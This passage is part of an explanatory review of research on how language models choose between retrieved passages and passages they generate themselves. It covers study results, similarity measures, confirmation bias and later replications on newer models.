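| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | 1,423 | 1,381 | 50.7% | 46.5% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 1,712 | 681 | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 2,389 | 1,042 | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 2,982 | 2,091 | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 3,064 | 2,604 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

One of the two passages always led the reader to the correct answer, so a reader that always chose that passage would score 100%. The best improvement over blind trust was less than four points.

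On Natural Questions, GPT-4 used the retrieved passage to correctly answer about 135 questions that it would have got wrong with its own passage. It also missed about 97 that it would have got right with its own passage, so the net gain was 38 questions out of 1,883. This helps explain why the hybrid set-ups that Li and colleagues tested gained so little on average.

Adding the generated passage to the retrieved one fixed more of GPT-4's answers than it spoiled. With the retrieved passage alone, GPT-4 would have answered 763 of these conflicts correctly. With both passages, it answered about 1,158 correctly. It lost 628 of the original 763, so the failures that prompted the study are real, but it gained 1,023 others.

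On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B did worse with both passages than with either one alone. It answered about 1,304 conflicts correctly from both, compared with 1,423 from the generated passage and 1,381 from the retrieved one. Nearly a fifth of its answers matched neither passage's answer, though some may have failed to match only because of extra words. When its answer did match one of the two, it was right about 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for always trusting the same passage, so especially poor choices between the passages did not cause the drop.

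GPT-4 also did better than its overall score suggests when it departed from its own passage. It followed the retrieved passage in only about 200 of the 1,883 conflicts. It was right in two-thirds of those cases, although the retrieved passage was right in just 41% of all the conflicts. This is consistent with GPT-4 needing a strong reason to depart from its own passage. It may have had weaker but still useful evidence against that passage in many of the other conflicts, but we can't tell from its final answers.

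How much a model should favor its own passage depends on the quality of both sources. GPT-4 followed its own passage in 84% of the Natural Questions conflicts, though that passage was right in only 59% of them. Llama 2 13B followed its own in 81%, though its passages were right only 52% of the time. With a stronger retrieval system, the retrieved text can be right more often than the model. In *Astute RAG* (2024), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten retrieved passages per question. When its memory and the retrieved text disagreed, its memory was right in 47.4% of cases and the retrieved text in 52.6%. In such a system, always trusting the generated passage would be slightly less accurate than always trusting the retrieved text.

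### Limits of the test

The scores describe selected conflicts, not ordinary use. GPT-4's 17.7% covers 763 of the 12,367 questions, and the 628 it missed are about 5% of the whole collection. On most questions, the two passages led to equally good or equally bad answers, or the answers failed the word-for-word filter.

Selecting for disagreement may also concentrate errors in the answer key. If the generated passage gives a correct answer that the key omits, and the retrieved passage gives the listed one, the test counts the generated passage as wrong. This could be a substantial problem for Natural Questions. Flawed questions and incomplete keys accounted for more than half of the apparent failures that Yu and colleagues reviewed. TriviaQA's keys accept more variation in wording; one lists six variants of "Hindenburg Line". The preference was about as strong on TriviaQA, so gaps in the keys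 probably don't explain most of it.

The researchers acknowledge that they gave each reader only one passage of each kind and asked only short factual questions. A working system might supply ten retrieved passages and one generated passage. If several retrieved passages name Rawalpindi, a reader might be less likely to answer "Karachi". A system that generates several passages from the same model may also repeat one mistake several times. The models also had no training in how to combine the two sources, unlike Yu and colleagues' hybrid system.

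The design also can't isolate authorship, because the generated passages differed from the retrieved ones in wording and structure and came from the reader's own memory. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports the opposite preference in a similar test, which paired true passages written by people with false ones written by a model. GPT favoured the true passages in 70.3% of cases on Natural Questions and 68.7% on MARCO, and LLaMA did so in 81.4% and 67.3%. Much of that study used model-written paraphrases of human passages, not background written freely in response to a question. If the false passages were also paraphrases, their wording would have been less direct and less closely matched to the question than that of the Karachi passage. Either way, model authorship alone is not enough to make a reader prefer a passage.

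### Repetitions on later models

Li and colleagues repeated the harder half of the test in 2026, giving a reader a correct retrieved document together with an incorrect generated one. With the retrieved text unaltered, the readers answered these shares of questions correctly:

| Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.1% | 14.2% |

These scores are almost the same as those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original experiment. A different research group therefore found the effect in two more model families or generations. But both readers are small open models from 2024, and the paper doesn't state how many questions it used. It also reports no scores for the opposite case, where only the generated document is right, so nobody can compare these readers with one that always trusts the generated document.

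No one appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 mini, but only with ordinary retrieval, not on conflicting passages. Newer models might do much better, since they have more facts in memory and can reason at length before answering, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would make this mistake.

Related tests suggest that, on questions a model can answer from memory, it resists a false passage better when it also sees a correct one. In Wang and colleagues' test, the false statement misled the models in 75.4% of cases on its own and in 21.0% when they also had the true one. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) likewise found that models coped better with a true and a false passage together than with a false passage alone. GPT-4 had less help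 from its memory when its own passage was wrong, since that passage came from the same memory.

Larger models can still do badly when sources disagree. In one setting of *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.7% with supporting evidence and 46.8% with conflicting evidence. Those conflicts were between different kinds of source, not between a retrieved passage and one the model had written. In a closer parallel, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that twelve models accepted errors from an outside source more readily when they were errors the models typically make themselves than when they were typical of other sources.

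GPT-5, a much stronger model than any reader in the original experiment, can also be persuaded by false text, but the effect depends on the quality of the text. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) measured how often models recognised realistic misinformation before and after they saw fabricated evidence for it. GPT-5 was right 96.0% of the time without the evidence and 94.0% with evidence from a simple baseline method. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% after one round of a method designed to produce more deceptive evidence, and to 58.8% after two. Ordinary background passages are not written to deceive, so the small drop under the baseline may be a better guide to their effect. But GPT-5 did not write that evidence, and the mistakes in a model's own passage are ones it already finds plausible.

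## Generated passages fit the question better

A generator starts from the question, so its passage usually repeats the question's words and states an answer early. A retrieved passage is an excerpt from a text that someone wrote for another purpose, and its answer may come halfway through, in different words. The generated passage's closer fit to the question is the first of the two main causes that *Blinded by Generated Contexts* proposes for models' preference for generated text.

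One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The answer is the Hindenburg Line. The generated passage turns the question into a statement and fills in the wrong name. It opens with "The Allies referred to the German defence line known as the 'Siegfried Line'", then gives the name as "Westwall" and the time as World War I.

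The retrieved passage, from Wikipedia, takes longer to reach the point. It first gives two meanings of "Siegfried Line", a German line from each world war, and describes the first as a line of forts and tank defences in northern France. It then adds that the British "referred to it as the 'Hindenburg Line'", a name the other Allies later adopted, but the reader has to work out which line "it" is.

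The retrieved passage cuts off at "commonly known in German as the", partway through a sentence about the second line. The next word is almost certainly "Westwall", which would have shown that the generated passage had the wrong war. The generated passage also dates the Westwall's construction to between 1936 and 1940, a clue to the mistake, but a reader can copy the name from its first sentence without noticing the date.

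### How much closer the fit is

The researchers measured the fit with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Siegfried Line question has 18 distinct words, and 11 of them recur in the first sentence of the generated passage. The question and that sentence have 22 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 11/22, or 0.50. The retrieved sentence with the correct answer shares only five words with the question ("the", "to", "as", "line" and "Allies") out of 29 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 5/29, or 0.17.

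The paper scores each sentence of a passage and keeps the highest score. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, generated passages averaged 0.37 and retrieved ones 0.18. A second measure, BERTScore, compares words by their numerical representations in a language model, so synonyms count as near matches. On this measure, generated passages averaged 0.90 and retrieved ones 0.86. The 0.04 difference is larger than it looks because BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. In the paper's worked examples, they all fall between 0.85 and 0.93.

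Relying on fit is often sensible. For "Who is the most successful UK solo artist in the USA?", GPT-3.5 wrote a passage that began by naming Elton John and had a Jaccard similarity of 0.69 to the question. The retrieved passage scored 0.14 and answered a different question, since it was about Jay Sean, at one time the most successful male British "urban" artist in the American charts. GPT-3.5 followed its own passage and answered correctly. Text that repeats a question's terms is usually more relevant to it, but it can still be false, as in the Westwall example.

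To see whether fit and preference go together, the researchers calculated the relative gap in similarity for each question $q$, where $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{ret}}$ are the generated and retrieved passages:

$$\Delta\text{sim} = \frac{\text{sim}(q, d_{\text{gen}}) - \text{sim}(q, d_{\text{ret}})}{\text{sim}(q, d_{\text{gen}}) + \text{sim}(q, d_{\text{ret}})}.$$

They ranked the questions by this gap, split them into five equal groups and computed DiffGR for each. The reader generally favoured the generated passage more strongly as the gap widened. They used only questions where the model's closed-book answer matched neither passage's answer, so agreement with that answer can't explain the trend.

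This evidence is correlational. The researchers tried to vary the similarity directly, but found it hard to get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it. The questions with the widest gaps in similarity may also be the ones whose retrieved passages are hardest to use, because those passages rely on synonyms or require an inference. The difficulty of the retrieved text, rather than word overlap, could then cause the preference.

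Similarity also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's preference for its own passages was weaker on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. For its next experiment, the paper reports both similarity and DiffGR on the same selection of questions. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's passages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for retrieved passages. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.40 and 0.18. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA, but DiffGR was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.75. The collections differ in other ways, so similarity may still have an effect, but something else must matter too.

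### Passages that break off

The second proposed cause is that retrieved passages are often incomplete. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so many passages begin or end mid-sentence, while a generated passage normally reaches a conclusion.

To test whether this matters, the researchers made three versions of each generated passage, all about as long as a retrieved one. For the complete version, they asked the model for a short passage. For the other two, they let the model write at length and then cut the text, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the word limit fell. They kept only questions where the three versions were about equally similar to the question. That left 323 Natural Questions items and 181 TriviaQA items for GPT-3.5, and 632 and 702 for Llama 2 13B. DiffGR against the retrieved passage was as follows:

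| Version of the generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut mid-sentence | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Losing the rest of the argument mattered much more than broken sentences, which made a difference of at most about 0.04. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed its own passages seven times as often as retrieved ones when its passages were complete, but less than three times as often when they were cut. For Llama 2 13B, the ratio fell from about 4 to 1.5.

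GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA was an exception, with only a small drop. Its passages there overlapped most with the questions, so an opening sentence that restated the question may have been enough for the model to rely on the passage.

The models still showed a preference for the generated passage in every case, even though both passages were now incomplete. This could be partly because the generated passages, even when cut, resembled the question more than the retrieved ones did.

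The cuts may have removed repetition as well as completeness, and repetition can itself be persuasive. In the Siegfried Line example, the short complete passage makes its false claim at the start and again at the end, while the cut version, taken from a longer text, makes it only once. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models web documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-70B reversed its answer in 69.8% of cases when the documents were paraphrases of one another and in 62.9% when they were distinct. This is only weak evidence about repetition within a single passage, because the study tested repetition across several documents.

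The experiment varied completeness only in the generated passages, because the researchers found it hard to do the same for the retrieved ones without changing other things, such as length. The results show that a complete ending makes a generated passage more convincing, but not how much more convincing a Wikipedia passage would be if it were cut at a better point.

### Rewriting retrieved text to fit the question

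Li and colleagues instead rewrote the retrieved text to read like a generated background passage, then repeated the conflict test.

They measured fit with what they call a style score. A language model receives a passage $d$ with an instruction to write a question that the passage can answer. The score is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the actual question $q$:

$$s(d, q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log P(q_t \mid q_{<t}, d).$$

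A score closer to zero means that the passage makes the question easier to predict. Generated passages averaged −1.35, a typical probability of about 26% per token, and retrieved passages averaged −2.53, or about 8%. Because the per-token probabilities multiply, a ten-token question would be more than 100,000 times as probable after a generated passage as after a retrieved one.

The name "style score" is a little misleading, because content affects the score as much as style does. A well-written passage on the wrong subject would still score badly.

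The rewriting model received the question and the top five retrieved passages, joined together. It also received four examples of generated background text on unrelated questions, so that it could copy their style but not their facts. It rewrote the passages, then revised the result twice. The researchers discarded any rewrite that didn't lead a reader to the correct answer, and scored the rest on the reader's answer and on how many of their statements the retrieved text supported. They then trained a small model with 1 billion parameters to imitate the best rewrites. Its rewrites had an average style score of −1.45, almost as high as the average for generated passages.

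When the correct retrieved document was rewritten and the false generated one was left unchanged, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 77.4% on Natural Questions and from 17.2% to 69.4% on TriviaQA. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 72.6% on Natural Questions and from 14.2% to 65.8% on TriviaQA. The false passage lost most of its influence, so that influence had depended heavily on the form of the retrieved document.

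Fit alone can't explain a gain this large. The rewritten text still fitted the question slightly less well than the generated text, so if only fit mattered, the reader should have chosen the correct passage about half the time at most, not 77% of the time. Readers may be better at identifying the correct passage when both are equally easy to use, but the rewriting also changed more than the style.

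One reason is that the rewriting model does some of the answering before the reader model sees the text. One question asks who wrote the lyrics of "Can't Get You Out of My Head". A competing method, which compresses retrieved text, produced a sentence listing Kylie Minogue, Cathy Dennis and Rob Davis as the song's writers, and the reader model answered "Kylie Minogue". The rewritten text credits the lyrics to Dennis and Davis alone, which already answers the question. Another question asks for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*. The reader model answered "Jerry" from compressed text about the cat and the mouse, whereas the rewritten text left out both and described Spike, the dog.

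The rewriting model may also have used more evidence than the reader had in the original test. In the main experiments, it used five retrieved passages. The paper doesn't state whether it also used five in the conflict test, or which version of the rewriting model that test used.

Rewriting also adds statements that the retrieved text doesn't support. These accounted for 9.2% of the statements from the trained model and 13.8% of those from the larger model it imitated, compared with 33.7% in freely generated passages. Some of these additions may be true facts stored in the rewriting model's parameters. The training rewarded rewrites that led to correct answers, so it could favour such additions. When the researchers selected training examples only for correct answers, without checking support, the unsupported share was 13.5%. Rewritten passages are therefore partly generated, and some of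 the improvement in accuracy may come from the rewriting model's own knowledge.

A cleaner test would compare two rewrites with the same facts, only one of which followed the wording of the question. Li and colleagues come closest when they test a version of their method without style examples. In ordinary question answering, without a planted false passage, this version did worse than the untouched retrieved text, so rewriting alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. The full method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ordinary Natural Questions items only from 42.6% to 44.6%, which suggests that presentation matters much more when another passage gives a competing answer.

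### Relevance against signs of credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) made a much smaller change to a passage. They only added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself to the beginning. This addition contains no evidence and doesn't favour either answer, yet it made models substantially more likely to give the answer the passage supported.

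They asked contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they used Google to find web pages on both sides and took the most relevant extract from each page. A model then read one extract for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer using only that text. They paired each extract with at least five from the other side and showed each pair in both orders. An extract's win-rate is the share of these trials in which the model chose the answer that the extract supported.

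An extract's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win-rate for four of the five models, including Llama 2 13B and an early version of Claude. It did not for GPT-4, but that analysis used only 38 extracts. These correlations have the same weakness as those in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, so the edits to the extracts are more informative. Wan and colleagues compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding keywords from the question raised the win-rate, as did adding one sentence that made the extract's position obvious.

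Adding scientific references or an author's contact details had a neutral or negative effect, as did making the text more technical, confident or objective, even though people tend to associate these features with credibility. The results for tone are harder to interpret because a language model made the edits and sometimes changed the argument. In one extract, the claim that a landline is "probably more secure than a cell phone" became, in the objective version, the claim that landlines "may offer more secure communication". The second claim is weaker, so a model could have good reason to find it less convincing.

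Similarity mattered less in later work on real search results. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) assembled 5,490 pairs of claims from fact-checking sites and evidence from the web. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to judge each claim with and without the evidence, and measured how far the evidence moved the answer in the direction it supported. Similarity between claim and evidence correlated only weakly with this effect. On Xie and colleagues' artificial conflicts, by contrast, word overlap was the best predictor of how much supporting evidence influenced Llama.

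This weakens the idea that similarity governs how models use text in general, but it is less informative about how they choose between two passages. The models saw one piece of evidence at a time, so they never had to choose between a more similar passage and a less similar one. Search engines and a ranking model that selects for relevance had also filtered the evidence, which probably left less variation in similarity to measure.

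Hagström and colleagues also found that Llama and Pythia relied more on contrary evidence when it came from fact-checking sites. They suggest that such sites use more assertive language and address the claim directly, much as a generated passage addresses the question. References to outside sources made little difference, in line with Wan's result. Augenstein (2026), one of the study's authors, concludes in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that no single feature predicts when a model will fail to use retrieved text.

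Wan and colleagues tested references and tone, but did not tell the models who had published each extract. Models can respond to who published a text when the wording gives them no reason to choose. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact and in the source named above them. Eleven of the models preferred government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

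In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a number, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different one. The outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how far a model changed its answer. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, but that was still small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

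By October 2026, some leading models gave great weight to a source's track record when the prompt stated it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting reports and stated how often each source had been right before. They then swapped the records and measured how much more often the models chose a report when its source had the better record. The increase was 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6.3 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. When asked directly, all four could identify the more reliable source at least 98% of the time, including the models that gave its record little or no weight when choosing a report.

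## Agreement with what the model already believes

A generated passage may also sway a reader because it agrees with the reader's closed-book answer, the answer the reader would give without any passage. If one model is both generator and reader, the passage and the closed-book answer come from the same weights. GPT-3.5's passage naming Karachi as Pakistan's capital, for example, may have confirmed an answer that GPT-3.5 already favoured. Researchers call this preference for agreeing evidence confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for one's existing opinions.

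### Establishing what a model believes

To exclude answers that were little more than guesses, Xie and colleagues used a separate model to check that each model's passage supported its answer. This checker was right in 99% of the 200 cases they reviewed by hand. They also excluded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage, as GPT-4 did on 3.9% of the PopQA questions and the open model Vicuna-33B on 16.6%. They suspected that in these cases the model found several answers about equally plausible.

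ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages for all eight models, but the researchers supplied the opposing answers. When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT had correctly answered Paris. The researchers replaced Paris with Néma, a town in Mauritania, and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for the new answer. The passage cites an official French government website and puts the royal palace in Néma.

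The models then answered the questions again with various passages in front of them, choosing between their original answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". If $f_m$ is how often a model chose its original answer and $f_c$ how often it chose the opposing one, its memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}.$$

### Swapped names and coherent falsehoods

Earlier studies made false passages by replacing one name with another, and models often ignored the replacement. Xie and colleagues got the same result with a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", despite instructions to use the supplied text. The rest of the sentence still described Washington. Larger models ignored such swaps more often than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they were better at detecting the mismatch.

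By contrast, the models rarely kept their answers when they saw only coherent false passages that opposed them. ChatGPT did so 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9% of the time. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer. Most involved common knowledge that is hard to override, or a passage that did not directly contradict the answer.

A generated background passage usually resembles the Néma passage more than the London sentence. The model builds the text around the wrong name, so most of the details fit that name.

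Models also drop wrong answers when given correct documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* retested models on questions they had answered wrongly, this time supplying a real document with the right answer. Llama2-7B repeated its wrong answer in only 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset. A model's memory alone therefore does little to stop it from accepting a well-written text, true or false.

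### One passage on each side

Memory may have more influence when the supplied passages disagree. The next table gives memorization ratios (in percent) on PopQA for four of the eight models. Each column heading shows how many of the passages supported the model's original answer.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
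| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 29.5 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 74.6 |

Xie and colleagues interpret the rise from the first column to the third as strong confirmation bias, but even an unbiased reader would choose an answer more often once a passage supported it. A better test is whether a model given one passage on each side keeps its answer more than half the time. GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time, but ChatGPT did so 43.0% of the time, slightly favouring the passage that contradicted its answer. Vicuna-7B was also below half, and the other five models were between 51% and 59%.

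A perfect judge of the passages would have sided with the model's original answer about half the time, since roughly half of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's original PopQA answers were correct, at least before the two checks removed some questions. GPT-4's figure therefore suggests a real bias, while ChatGPT's doesn't.

GPT-4 wrote its own supporting passages, but ChatGPT wrote the opposing ones, so GPT-4 might have been responding to how the passages were written. That seems unlikely to explain much, because a pilot test on 1,000 items found models equally receptive to opposing passages whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT had written them.

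The order of the passages had a large effect in some models, which the averages don't show. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when its own passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage did. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. In later experiments, Naphade found that models were less likely to reverse their answer when the confirming document came first, the opposite of Llama2-7B's pattern.

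GPT-4 also kept its answer more often when the question was about a well-known subject. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, it did so about 80% of the time. This is partly sensible, because a model is more likely to be right about a subject that appears often in its training data.

Models generally followed the majority of the passages, although GPT-4 kept its answer half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both kept their answers more often with two passages on each side than with one. Xie and colleagues interpret this as stronger confirmation bias, but some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, so the kind of evidence changed along with the amount.

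A passage may reinforce the model's answer without arguing for it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors* added each model's wrong answer after the correct document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B then repeated its mistake in 12.5% of cases, up from 1.4% without the addition. Any wrong name in the same place might have caused some of that rise. Still, a generated passage often contains the model's own wrong answer, and presents it much more persuasively than text labelled as unrelated.

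ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with confirmation bias as the main reason for following generated passages. ChatGPT wrote both passages in Xie's test, so both were complete and directly addressed the question, yet it did not favour the one that matched its belief. Its memorization ratio of 43.0% would be −0.14 on the DiffGR scale. A slightly later version of the same model, GPT-3.5, scored about 0.66 when choosing between its own wrong passage and a correct retrieved one on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the form of the passages mattered more than agreement with memory.

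### When all three answers differ

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested this more directly. The researchers took the questions where only the retrieved passage was right and asked each reader to answer them closed-book. They kept the questions where the closed-book answer, the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer all differed. On these questions, agreement with the closed-book answer cannot explain why a reader followed the generated passage.

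On Natural Questions, with each model reading its own passages, the final answers matched these sources (in percent):

| Model | Questions | Generated passage | Retrieved passage | Closed-book answer | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 342 | 66.1 | 18.7 | 2.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 457 | 67.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 841 | 69.9 | 18.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,002 | 60.4 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 16.3 |

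The preference barely changed. DiffGR rose from 0.66 to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and fell from 0.60 to 0.58 for Llama 2 13B. GPT-4's score fell a little more, from 0.62 to 0.56, which fits its stronger confirmation bias in Xie's experiment. The researchers conclude that confirmation bias is not the primary cause.

Memory could still have affected which passage a model chose, despite the tiny share for closed-book answers. To give its closed-book answer, a model had to reject both passages in front of it, which models rarely do.

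### What one closed-book answer leaves out

The test treats a model's single closed-book answer as everything the model believes. The GPT-3.5 results give a reason to doubt this. Of the 857 conflicts in which GPT-3.5's own passage was wrong, 457 passed the filter because its closed-book answer differed from both passages' answers. Some of these differences may be only in wording. In the rest, the same model gave one answer when asked directly and another when asked for a background passage.

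Suppose that, for the question about Pakistan's temporary capital, a model's memory gives Lahore a probability of 40%, Karachi 35% and Rawalpindi 5%. It answers "Lahore" when asked directly, then happens to write a passage about Karachi. If the retrieved passage supports Rawalpindi, the filter counts this as a three-way disagreement, yet the model considered Karachi seven times as likely as Rawalpindi before it read anything. For an ideal reasoner, reading the passages $E$ would change those odds as follows:

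$$\frac{P(\text{Karachi} \mid E)}{P(\text{Rawalpindi} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{Karachi})}{P(\text{Rawalpindi})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{Karachi})}{P(E \mid \text{Rawalpindi})}.$$

If the passages were equally good evidence for the two cities, the last fraction would be 1 and the odds would stay at seven to one for Karachi. Language models may not follow this rule, but it shows how a model's memory could lead it to favour a generated passage that contradicts its closed-book answer.

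Some later work measures knowledge in ways that allow for this. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model's knowledge by the scores the model gives to all candidate answers, not by the answer it states. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts a claim as a model's belief only if the model supports it under several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative.

The form of the request matters even for recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appeared and had it either complete the statement or answer a question. They then asked four questions without the text, two of which reversed the fact. For example, one fact was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be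 able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. Without reasoning first, they still could not reliably answer questions about roughly 25% to 33% of them. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact when asked directly, yet recall it in a more article-like context. Asking for a background passage may also help it recall such facts, though Calderon and colleagues did not test that.

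The three-way test therefore rules out that readers follow generated passages simply because those passages repeat their closed-book answers. It doesn't rule out that readers assign the answers in those passages a fairly high probability. A stricter test would sample many closed-book answers to each question and keep only questions where the generated passage's answer never appeared among them.

### Errors that stay close to the truth

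Experiments that vary how wrong a passage is provide evidence that plausibility matters. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and paired each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

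When the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, the models adopted the document's answer at these rates:

| Model | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% |

The paper's summary says that models do this "over 60% of the time", but that is true only of the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus did it about half as often. In a separate comparison, adding four related documents lowered GPT-4o's rate from 58.2% to 38.3%.

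The further a document's answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. When asked without a document what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee, GPT-4o said 1975; the correct answer is 1976. It accepted 1965 from an altered document but rejected 1899 and 2053. When asked to name a tennis player's doubles partner, it accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the correct name, Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

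Sun, Bai and Dredze found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. They told it to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge, but also showed it a passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim and 71.8% when the contrary claim was implausible. For example, a plausible claim about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos is that the planet's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so when GPT-5.2 followed them, it disobeyed its instructions but did not necessarily say something false.

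ConflictBank, an earlier study of a much larger collection, found a similar result. According to a summary in *MillStone* (2025), reasonable-looking claims close to a model's own knowledge confused models more than explicit factual errors did.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors a model invents tend to fall within the range it accepts. *ClashEval* used false values chosen without regard to what each model expected, so many were easy to reject. A generator picks a wrong name because its weights make that name fairly probable in that sentence. It is unlikely to write "Bubbleyumya" in a background passage, and it later uses the same weights to judge the name it did write.

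A model's uncertainty complicates this inference. Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document more readily when they had been less sure of the answer they gave without it. For each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Where their memory is weak, models often invent details, but they should also be more open to a correct retrieved passage.

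### Memory and supplied text in current models

Models from 2026 still readily drop their own answer when a single source contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates are close to those Xie and colleagues found in 2023 using coherent passages rather than single assertive sentences.

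The models resisted more when the conversation already contained their own closed-book answer. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, but only to 96.0% for Gemini. Popularity again made a difference, with GPT-5.5 giving up its answer on 94.6% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. The earlier answer may not account for the whole drop, because in the second prompt the models were also told that a new source disagreed, which may have made them more cautious.

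Instructions had a larger effect than either popularity or an earlier answer. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, while the open model DeepSeek V3 did so 70.8% of the time. The leading models could therefore often ignore a false sentence, but by default they based their answers on it.

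Models do worse when the misleading context consists mainly of worked examples. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the leading models tested, gave the true answer in 49.6% of cases and the answer suggested by the context in 40.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true answer in 12.9% of cases and followed the context in 81.9%. Larger Qwen3 models learned better from examples in the prompt but were less able to resist misleading ones.

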